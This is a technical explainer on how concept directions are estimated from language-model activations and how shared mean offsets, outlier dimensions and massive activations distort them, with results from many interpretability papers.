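# How off-center activations and outlier dimensions distort concept directions in language models, and how to correct for them

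## How a concept direction is estimated from activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, look in the activations for concepts that shape the model's output, such as whether a statement is true or whether a character in a story is sad. Much of their work assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called the concept direction. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can use a concept direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in a text, and to push the model toward or away from it. They have to estimate the direction from examples because nothing in the network labels it.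 The usual estimators are short formulas, and each can return a direction that doesn't represent the concept.

### Activations, layers and token positions

An activation is the fixed-size list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies, each activation has 5,376 numbers. Such an activation can be treated as a point in a space with 5,376 coordinates, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

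Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 32, 36 and 42 layers. Each layer reads from a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) compares studying the residual stream to analyzing a program's intermediate memory. Researchers can also record the output of a single component, such as an attention head, but "activation" on its own means the residual stream.

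A model produces one activation per token at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which layer and which tokens to use. The common practice is to try every layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and found the largest effects around layer 13. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes two conventions for choosing tokens. One uses the last token of the prompt, which captures the model's state just before it starts to answer, and the other averages over all the tokens of the answer. Scherbakov and colleagues average over the tokens of a story, leaving out the first 50.

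The choice of token can determine what the analysis finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected activations at the final punctuation mark of simple true and false statements. When they used the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### Four estimators

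Estimating a concept direction starts with positive examples, which express the concept, and usually negative examples, which do not. We write $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for their activations, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the number of each.

The simplest estimator is the mean of one class:

$$\mu^+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i x_i^+$$

It needs no negative examples, which is convenient when a concept has no obvious opposite. (What is the opposite of a fantasy story?)

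The second estimator, the difference of means, subtracts the average of the negative examples:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Panickssery and colleagues paired each positive example with a negative one. Both contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, which matches the behavior of interest in the positive example and its opposite in the negative one. The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing changes the data but not the formula. Scherbakov and colleagues did something similar for 1,036 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 that express its opposite, and the two stories in a pair share a setup, genre and language.

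The negative class doesn't have to be the concept's opposite. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracts the mean over 100 unrelated nouns. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over stories about one emotion and subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions in their list. Difference of means is a simple formula, but in *AxBench*, a benchmark with 500 concepts per task, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found it among the best methods for detecting a concept in text.

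The third estimator is the first principal component, or PC1, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most:

$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the set, and subtracting it is called centering. The formula contains no labels. Researchers feed it quite different things:

- Wu and colleagues use the positive examples only, minus their own mean.
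- Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, first compute one average activation for each of several hundred characters that a model can play, then take PC1 across the characters.
- *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes differences between pairs of activations and finds PC1 of those.

PC1 has no inherent sign, because $u$ and $-u$ explain the same variance. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign at each layer by a majority rule over labeled examples. A difference of means doesn't need this step, because by definition it points from the negatives to the positives.

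The last of the four is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the bias term $c$ until $p$ is close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones, and $w$ then serves as the concept direction. Marks and Tegmark center their data and fit probes without a bias term. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the centers of the two classes, whereas the probe fits all the training activations and can separate classes that the difference of means separates poorly.

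### Reading and steering

Reading means scoring a new activation $x$ against a direction $d$. The usual score is the projection, a dot product $x \cdot d$, which Wu and colleagues and *Representation Engineering* both use. Scherbakov and colleagues use the cosine instead:

$$\cos(x, d) = \frac{x \cdot d}{\|x\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine runs from $-1$ to $1$ and does not depend on the lengths of the two vectors. Researchers also use it to compare two directions, for instance to check whether two estimators give similar results.

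Steering means changing $x$ while the model runs, so that all later layers compute with the altered vector. To add a concept, one adds the direction, which in this role is a steering vector:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

A negative $\alpha$ steers the model in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 with $\alpha = 1$ and lowered it to 0.45 with $\alpha = -1$. Their vector for sycophancy barely worked on the same test. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.56 with $\alpha = -1$.

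The length of the added vector depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of $d$. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore rescale each vector to length 1 and multiply it by the average length of the activations at that layer, so $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues also report steering strengths relative to the average activation length.

To remove a concept, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

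$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

After this step the projection of $x$ on $d$ is exactly zero.

A direction can classify activations well but steer the model poorly. Marks and Tegmark estimated a truth direction from statements about cities, once with a logistic-regression probe and once with the difference of means. Probes built with the two methods classified statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. Marks and Tegmark then added each direction to the activations of false vocabulary statements to see whether the model would label them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the probe direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77. For turning true statements false, the scores were 0.19 and 0.90. The gap mostly closed in the larger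 LLaMA-2-70B, where the probe direction scored 0.55 and the difference of means 0.58 for turning false statements true, and 0.99 and 0.89 for the reverse.

### The additive model

One way to see why the estimators disagree is to write down what an activation might be made of. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, use a sum of three parts:

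$$x = b + a f + v$$

The vector $b$ is the shared offset, which is the mean of activations over ordinary text. It is common to nearly all inputs and usually far from zero. The vector $f$ is the concept direction, and the number $a$ is how strongly this input expresses the concept. The vector $v$ contains everything else, including the topic, the grammar, and the identity of the token. An estimator is useful to the extent that it returns $f$, up to a scale factor.

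If the $v$ parts are independent and average to zero, the mean of one class approaches $b + \bar{a} f$ as the number of examples grows, where $\bar{a}$ is the average strength. The offset $b$ remains because it is the same in every example. Jorgensen and colleagues show its effect in GPT-2 XL. They averaged activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the five tokens that best matched each average. All three lists were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

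In the difference of means, $b$ cancels:

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = (\bar{a}^+ - \bar{a}^-) f + (\bar{v}^+ - \bar{v}^-)$$

Any remaining error is in the second bracket. Part of it is due to chance and shrinks with more data. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors for the same concept from separate samples of eight stories per side, and the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories, and was at least 0.994 between vectors from two halves of the full set of 1,000. Even the vectors from eight stories per side separated unseen stories fairly well, so good classification is weak evidence that the direction is right.

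The rest of the bracket is systematic, so more data does not remove it. In the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, activations always separate by whether the final letter is A or B. If the positive answer were always A, the difference of means would reproducibly contain the letter as well as the behavior. Wehner and colleagues advise randomizing the order of the answers for this reason.

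PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, so it returns $f$ when $a$ varies more across the data than anything in $v$ does, and otherwise it returns some part of $v$. If the activations aren't centered, it can return $b$ instead. In a favorable case from Lu and colleagues, PC1 across characters seemed to measure how close a character is to the model's default assistant persona, and its cosine with the corresponding difference of means was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models they tested. They still recommend the difference of means, because PC1 isn't guaranteed to capture the same concept in another model.

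Taking PC1 of pair differences cancels $b$ within each pair. But if every difference runs from negative to positive, their average is the difference of means, so centering them removes that signal and leaves only the variation between pairs. *Representation Engineering* flips the sign of every other difference, which brings the average near zero and lets the concept survive centering as variance. Another option is to skip centering at this step. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that PC1 of uncentered differences converges on the difference of means when the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread of the differences. Across 102 combinations of concept and model, the two estimators differed by only 0.007 on held-out data.

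The term $b$ adds the same amount to every probe score, so the probe's bias term can absorb it. But if $v$ includes variation along another feature's direction, and that direction is not perpendicular to $f$, logistic regression tilts $w$ away from $f$ to reduce the other feature's effect on the scores. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance $\Sigma$ within each class, $w$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$. The probe therefore gives less weight to directions in which $v$ varies a lot. This helps it classify examples, and it may be why the probe's direction had so little effect when Marks and Tegmark added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations.

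The additive model is an approximation that assumes a single $f$ for each concept. Scherbakov and colleagues observe that contrasting the same concept with different opposites gives different directions, and they treat a direction as defined by both the concept and its opposite.

### A three-coordinate example

A toy case with three numbers per activation keeps the parts apart. Half the examples are positive and half negative.

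| Coordinate | What it holds | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The concept | Average 4 | Average 2 |
| Second | A constant | Always 10 | Always 10 |
| Third | Something unrelated | Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | Mean 0, standard deviation 5 |

The overall mean is $(3, 10, 0)$ and the true concept direction is $f = (1, 0, 0)$. In the additive model, $b$ is the overall mean, $a$ averages $+1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones, and $v$ is nonzero only in the third coordinate. The zero point of $a$ is a convention, since setting $b = (0, 10, 0)$ and letting $a$ average 4 for positive examples and 2 for negative ones would give the same activations.

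The second coordinate represents a large shared offset. The third represents a mild outlier dimension, a single coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of the others. Both are large compared with the concept, which shifts the first coordinate by only 2 between the classes. A perfect estimator would return a positive multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$.

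## The shared offset and what the model uses it for

The toy example has a constant 10 in the second coordinate and a large spread in the third. Researchers call both anisotropy, because in both cases activations lie unevenly over the possible directions. The shared name has caused a good deal of confusion. A model's activations can have a mean far from zero without unequal variances, or unequal variances with a mean near zero.

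### Two kinds of anisotropy and how to measure them

Let $b$ be the mean of the activations, as before, and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The average squared length of an activation then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The offset is large when $\|b\|^2$ makes up much of the total $\|b\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. The variance is uneven across directions when a few of them account for most of $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$.

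Two made-up clouds of activations, each with 1,000 coordinates, show the difference between being off-center and having an outlier dimension. In cloud A, every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 50 units from the origin. In cloud B, the mean is zero, one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50, and the other 999 have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | Cloud A (offset only) | Cloud B (unequal variance only) |
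|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of random pairs | about 0.71 | 0 |
| Length of the mean, as a share of typical activation length | about 0.85 | 0 |
| Share of variance along PC1 | 0.1% | about 71% |
| Principal components needed for half the variance | 500 | 1 |

The mean cosine is the most common measure. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed it by picking words at random from different sentences and averaging the cosines between their activations. For independent draws $x$ and $y$ it has a simple exact form:

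$$\mathbb{E}\cos(x, y) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\frac{x}{\|x\|} \right\|^2$$

So the mean cosine is the squared length of the average activation after every activation is rescaled to length 1. It does not reflect the spread in cloud B, because the large coordinate there is negative as often as positive. When all activations are about equally long, the mean cosine is close to $\|b\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, the square of the second measure in the table.

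The other two rows describe variance around the mean, so the offset doesn't affect them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, center the activations and report the share of variance along PC1. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report an effective dimension, the fraction of principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, with thresholds from 50% to 95%.

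The difference matters in real models, including GPT-2. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) uses a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly even. Both the offset and the variances affect this score. Subtracting the overall mean raised BERT's score from 0.00005 to 0.010, but GPT-2's score stayed practically zero. Even when Rajaee and Pilehvar sorted the activations into clusters and centered each one, GPT-2's activations still lay stretched out along a line. Random pairs on such a line have a mean cosine near zero, which Ethayarajh's measure would count as no anisotropy.

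*IsoScore*, by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, likewise concludes that the mean cosine isn't a suitable measure of isotropy, the absence of anisotropy. The later *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) defines isotropy as equal variance in every dimension. Cloud A is perfectly isotropic by that definition, however far it is from the origin. A claim that a model "is anisotropic" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it relies on.

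### From word vectors to language models

The shared offset also appears in word vectors from before transformers, when each word had one fixed vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several sets of these vectors and found that the mean's length was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted the mean, the variances were still very unequal across directions, with much of the squared length of most vectors in about 8 of 300 directions. They removed both kinds of anisotropy by subtracting first the mean and then the leading components.

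Ethayarajh extended the question to models whose vector for a word depends on its context. In GPT-2, the mean cosine between vectors for random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. If the activations have similar lengths, a mean cosine of 0.6 implies that the mean activation is about three quarters as long as a typical activation, well above the range for static word vectors. BERT and the older ELMo model also had non-zero mean cosines in all their contextual layers. Jorgensen and colleagues later found non-zero means in a range of open models.

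*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) offered an explanation for why models with such crowded activations work surprisingly well. It reported that the activations form separate clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and that they are isotropic within each one. Rajaee and Pilehvar found the same for BERT and the related model RoBERTa but not for GPT-2, and they suspect that the mean cosine explains the disagreement.

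### The dispute over its origin

The early explanation attributed the offset to rare words. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. Each step therefore pushes nearly all token vectors in a common direction, and rare tokens get almost no other push, so the vectors drift together over training.

Rare tokens don't seem to fully explain the drift, because it also appears in models without a vocabulary of rare tokens. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that process text as characters or bytes. All of them had a clearly positive mean cosine in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have higher values than the rest. Transformers for speech had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for image models were mixed.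 MiT looked isotropic, and ViT had low values in every layer.

Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause inside self-attention, which moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. When they added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the dot products moved away from zero and attention became sharper, with more weight on a few tokens. In checkpoints from a BERT model's training, the mean query and mean key drifted along a shared axis as attention sharpened. They argue that training favors sharp attention and that a shared offset is an easy way to produce it.

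The experiment on untrained blocks shows that an offset can sharpen attention, but not that this is why trained models have one. The evidence from training covers queries and keys in one BERT run, and the residual stream could behave differently. Godey and colleagues also report that in some models, including GPT-2, the length of the mean isn't significantly correlated with the mean cosine across layers. This is weaker evidence against the offset than it looks, because the mean cosine depends on the length of the mean relative to that of the activations, which usually get longer from layer to layer.

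In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found a counterexample in the large models of Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints. These models have isotropic embedding spaces. Machina and Mercer traced this to the final LayerNorm, which standardizes an activation and then applies a learned scale and bias to each coordinate. They also found that anisotropic models develop differently during training than earlier theories predicted.

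The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. One counterexample refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, but we can't infer anything about earlier layers from a final LayerNorm that evens out the activations. Interpretability researchers mostly work on those earlier layers, where the Pythia models look much like others. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the share of variance along PC1 grew during the training of Pythia-2.8B and then stabilized. Across the decoder models they examined (models that, like GPT-2, predict the next token), this share peaked in the middle layers. In Li and Subramani's data, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% or even 95% of the variance dropped sharply to very few in the middle layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, but changed gradually with depth in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. The sharp drops coincided with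 outlier dimensions.

Researchers have not settled on a single cause since then. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work, including both 2024 papers, mixed up different measures. It also reports that the training settings batch size and weight decay strongly affect the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations occupy. Larger batches raised the effective rank without reliably improving the model. Some differences between models are therefore probably side effects of how they were trained. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) return to word frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens (a correlation of about −0.5). Their measurements of gradients, the signals that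 drive each training update, suggest that training amplifies directions along which the activations already vary.

Opinion on whether anisotropy is a defect has shifted too. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that strict isotropy rules out clusters, and so conflicts with the aim of separating classes by a linear boundary. That argument is about variance, though, and doesn't settle whether the model uses the offset.

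### The offset as a threshold

The most direct evidence that the model uses the shared offset comes from *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026). Most of the experiments use Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Tuomi computed the mean activation over ordinary text at each layer, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each document, where extreme values tend to occur.

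Between layers 2 and 28 of Phi-2, the average length of an activation grew from 26 to 132, and the length of the mean activation grew from 8.7 to 51. The ratio of the second to the first stayed between 0.33 and 0.44. In an untrained copy with random weights, it climbed steadily from 0.54 to 0.78. So random weights also produce an offset, but the roughly constant ratio came from training. Nearly every layer adds a small vector pointing in roughly the same direction, and these vectors add up to the offset.

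The offset matters to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. An MLP has thousands of hidden units, and each one computes a weighted sum of its input:

$$z = w \cdot \tilde{x} + c$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the activation after LayerNorm, $w$ is the unit's weight vector and $c$ is its bias parameter. A nonlinear function lets positive values of $z$ through and reduces most negative ones to nearly zero. Tuomi calls this function a gate and says that the unit fires when the gate's output is high enough. The average of $z$ over ordinary text is exactly $w \cdot \tilde{b} + c$, where $\tilde{b}$ is the mean of $\tilde{x}$ over the same text.

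In Phi-2, the offset sets most of a unit's firing threshold, and the bias parameter $c$ contributes almost nothing. At layer 10, the median of the offset term $w \cdot \tilde{b}$ is −1.23 and the median of $c$ is −0.02. A unit with those values fires only if the rest of its input contributes more than about 1.25. Without the offset, any contribution above 0.02 would make $z$ positive. The offset term outweighed the bias parameter in more than 99.9% of units at the middle layers Tuomi measured. The median unit in Phi-2 is active at 7.6% of token positions, compared with 48% in the untrained copy.

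Tuomi tested the idea by changing the running model. The edit rescales the part of each activation that lies along the mean direction $\hat{b}$, the mean scaled to length 1:

$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - 1)(x \cdot \hat{b})\,\hat{b}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, $\alpha = 2$ doubles that part, and $\alpha = 0$ deletes it, which is the same step researchers use to delete a concept. As a control, Tuomi subtracted a vector of the same size along a random direction. The table shows how deletion affects the model's predictions and how often units fire (output above 0.5). KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those of the unedited model, and it is zero if they don't change.

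| Layer edited | Change in share firing, offset deleted | Change in share firing, control | KL, offset deleted | KL, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.103 | +0.003 | 1.43 | 0.020 |
| 10 | +0.086 | +0.002 | 0.52 | 0.022 |
| 14 | +0.075 | +0.003 | 0.27 | 0.025 |

At layer 10, the share was 0.0105 before the edit, so deleting the offset increased firing about ninefold. Halving the offset also increased firing, but by less. Doubling it reduced firing only slightly, because there was little left to suppress. Later layers add to the offset again, so Phi-2 recovers from a deletion at one layer. Deleting the offset at every measured layer from the sixth on raised the KL divergence to 4.38, compared with 0.65 for the untrained copy.

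The units depend on this particular direction. Deleting it also shortens the activation, which makes LayerNorm scale everything else up, so Tuomi kept the length about the same at layer 10 by moving the deleted part onto another direction. Moving it onto a random direction released almost as much firing as deletion did (+0.078 against +0.085). Moving it onto the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with that of layer 10, released hardly any (+0.003) and left a KL divergence of only 0.004.

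Edited activations may also be unlike any that occur in normal use, but Tuomi found a real input with a similar effect. When the text is one token repeated over and over, LayerNorm divides by a much larger number than usual, and the offset nearly vanishes from the MLP's input. At layer 24, the share of positions at which units were active rose from 0.087 to 0.791. Four distinct tokens in the text were enough to prevent this, so ordinary writing doesn't trigger it.

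### How far the finding extends

Tuomi repeated the comparison of $w \cdot \tilde{b}$ with $c$ in eight other models and found the same mechanism in six: GPT-2-medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B and SmolLM2. In two of these, Tuomi also rescaled the offset while the model ran. Deleting it at one middle layer raised the share of positions at which units were active by 0.318 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.302 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with KL divergences of 3.60 and 0.59, respectively. Qwen2.5 is a particularly clear case because its gates have no bias parameter, so only the offset keeps their values low.

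The exceptions were the two models from Meta's OPT family. Their offset is also large, and on its own it would inhibit the units about as strongly as GPT-2's does, but the learned bias in OPT's LayerNorm nearly cancels it. So one can't infer an offset's function from its size. The cancellation makes sense if the network needs a threshold but the source of that threshold matters little. The OPT models were the only ones in the set that use ReLU, so it is unclear whether ReLU or something else about OPT is responsible.

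The constant share of 0.33 to 0.44, the results with replacement directions, and the results of deletion at many layers come only from Phi-2. The similarity of mean directions between layers did not hold in Pythia-1.4B, where the cosine was 0.41, lower than in its untrained copy. None of the models has more than 2.7 billion parameters. In Phi-2, the offset is largely separate from the outlier dimensions, but Tuomi cites evidence that in models with strong massive activations, the mean is concentrated in those few dimensions. Deleting the offset in such models could therefore do damage for different reasons than in Phi-2.

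Tuomi trained two small models that were identical except that one had its attention switched off, so it could only predict each token from the one before. Both developed thresholds that depended on the offset to a similar degree. This suggests that attention isn't necessary for an offset that the MLP relies on, though one training run for each model is thin evidence.

### Subtracting the offset and deleting it

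Researchers use "removing the mean" for both centering data and deleting the offset. To center data, they record activations, subtract $b$ from the copies, and compute principal components or cosines from the result, which leaves the model's output unchanged. To delete the offset, they subtract $b$ while the model runs, so every later layer computes with the altered activation.

The formula for the hidden unit shows why the two differ in their consequences:

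$$w \cdot (\tilde{x} - \tilde{b}) + (c + w \cdot \tilde{b}) = w \cdot \tilde{x} + c$$

Subtracting the offset would be harmless if each unit's bias parameter increased by $w \cdot \tilde{b}$ to compensate. Nothing makes this adjustment in a running model, so the units lose the thresholds that the offset provided. An analyst can keep track of the term on paper, but an analysis of centered activations that omits this term can only show which inputs excite a unit, not why the unit is usually off.

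Centering a steering vector is also harmless, because it changes the added vector and leaves the model's own offset in place. An uncentered class mean contains $b$, so adding it with $\alpha = 1$ gives the activation a second copy of the offset, much as Tuomi's doubling did. In Phi-2, that doubling produced a KL divergence of 0.055 to 0.110, depending on the layer. This is far less than deleting the offset produced at layers 6 and 10, but about three to four times the effect of a random vector of the same size.

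Even in an analysis, the subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of $b$, and Tuomi found that $b$ depends on the kind of text. In Phi-2, the mean directions from different sets of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with each other, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean direction from code. If the prose and code means are equally long, subtracting the prose mean from activations on code leaves a shared vector 57% to 69% as long as the original offset.

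## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In Phi-2, the shared offset is largely separate from the few coordinates with extreme values. Those coordinates also cause problems, because one or two of an activation's several thousand coordinates can determine most of its length and direction. Papers use "outlier" for several kinds of extreme value, which differ in size, in the tokens and layers where they occur, and in their effect on the model.

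### Definitions and detection

"Outlier dimension" usually means a coordinate with large values at many tokens. Researchers who store models at low numerical precision noticed these coordinates early, because a few large values force the number format to cover a wide range. One of their rules counts a coordinate if its absolute value exceeds 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 texts. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 such coordinates, respectively.

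A massive activation is a single extreme value at one coordinate of one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues require an absolute value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 numbers, and only four qualified: 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. In this model, massive activations always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. The text hardly affects them, and over 100 texts the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Neither coordinate was among the 10 outlier dimensions.

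In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments fell in the top 1% of all absolute values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. A test for massive activations found none in the last layer.

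| | Outlier dimension | Massive activation | Last-layer outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Many | Very few, often the first | At least half |
| Layers | Many | Mostly the middle ones | The last |
| Detection | Above 6 at enough layers, tokens and texts | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Median value in the layer's top 1% |
| Apparent role | Varies by model | Constant term in attention | Raises the scores of frequent tokens |

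The categories in the table overlap. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2025) shows that some coordinates in GPT2-Medium have extreme values at every position, with the most extreme at the first token. Whether a coordinate counts as an outlier dimension also depends on which tokens are included. If a coordinate is 2,557 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and zero everywhere else, its standard deviation is about 40. Ranking coordinates by variance will then identify it as an outlier dimension, but not if the first token is dropped.

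The thresholds also depend on model size. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note that small models show the same pattern at lower values. The researchers therefore pick the token with the largest activations and take its largest coordinate at the layer where the ratio of maximum to median peaks. Because the median shrinks during training, this ratio can keep rising while the maximum falls.

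### Outliers and word frequency

Outlier dimensions were first reported in BERT. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) showed that unusually large LayerNorm weights occur in the same few coordinates across layers. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) replicated the result. Puccetti and colleagues set the LayerNorm parameters for coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base to zero, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Doing the same to two random coordinates made no difference.

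Puccetti and colleagues also found that the size of the activation in these coordinates correlates with the input token's frequency in the training data. To test whether frequency is a cause, they trained small BERT models from scratch. Removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy by 12.7 points when the training text was ordinary, but by only 2.4 points when they had replaced many frequent words with random rare ones. The replacement also garbled the grammar and made the model worse overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate frequency.

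Macocco and colleagues link last-layer outliers to token frequency through the model's predictions. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 last-layer coordinates are outliers. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 points. Zeroing the outliers also raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When only the outliers were kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 cases. The outliers raise the score of "the" even where the full model predicts a word like "States", and the other coordinates have to outweigh them.

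This pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outliers hardly changed accuracy. In Stable-12B it hurt accuracy badly, but the outliers didn't make any particular tokens more likely. As with the shared offset, an outlier's size alone doesn't show what it does in the model.

### How a massive activation arises

Massive activations have a clearer origin. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through the Llama and Qwen families, and in LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of the second layer's MLP. MLPs in these models multiply two versions of their input:

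$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{x}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde{x}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Because $\tilde{x}$ enters twice, the output can grow with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that for the few affected coordinates $k$, the output is roughly

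$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$ and nearly the same unit vector $s$ for all of them. A token whose normalized activation points along $s$ therefore gets extreme values in all these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token's activation points along $s$ because the token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map turns the activation toward $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% developed massive activations in all seven models. Periods and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

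Later layers add values roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values stay in the residual stream until near the end of the network. An MLP then cancels them (at layer 31 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B) by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

Every layer in between normalizes the activation before using it. Suppose a token's activation has 2,557 and −1,507 in its two extreme coordinates, the averages from LLaMA2-7B, and about 0.2 in a typical one. RMSNorm, the variant of LayerNorm in these models, divides by the root mean square over all 4,096 coordinates. The extreme values become about 55 and −32, and the typical one becomes 0.004, so almost nothing specific to the token remains. Activations of such tokens that differed before the second layer's MLP have cosines close to 1 with each other after it.

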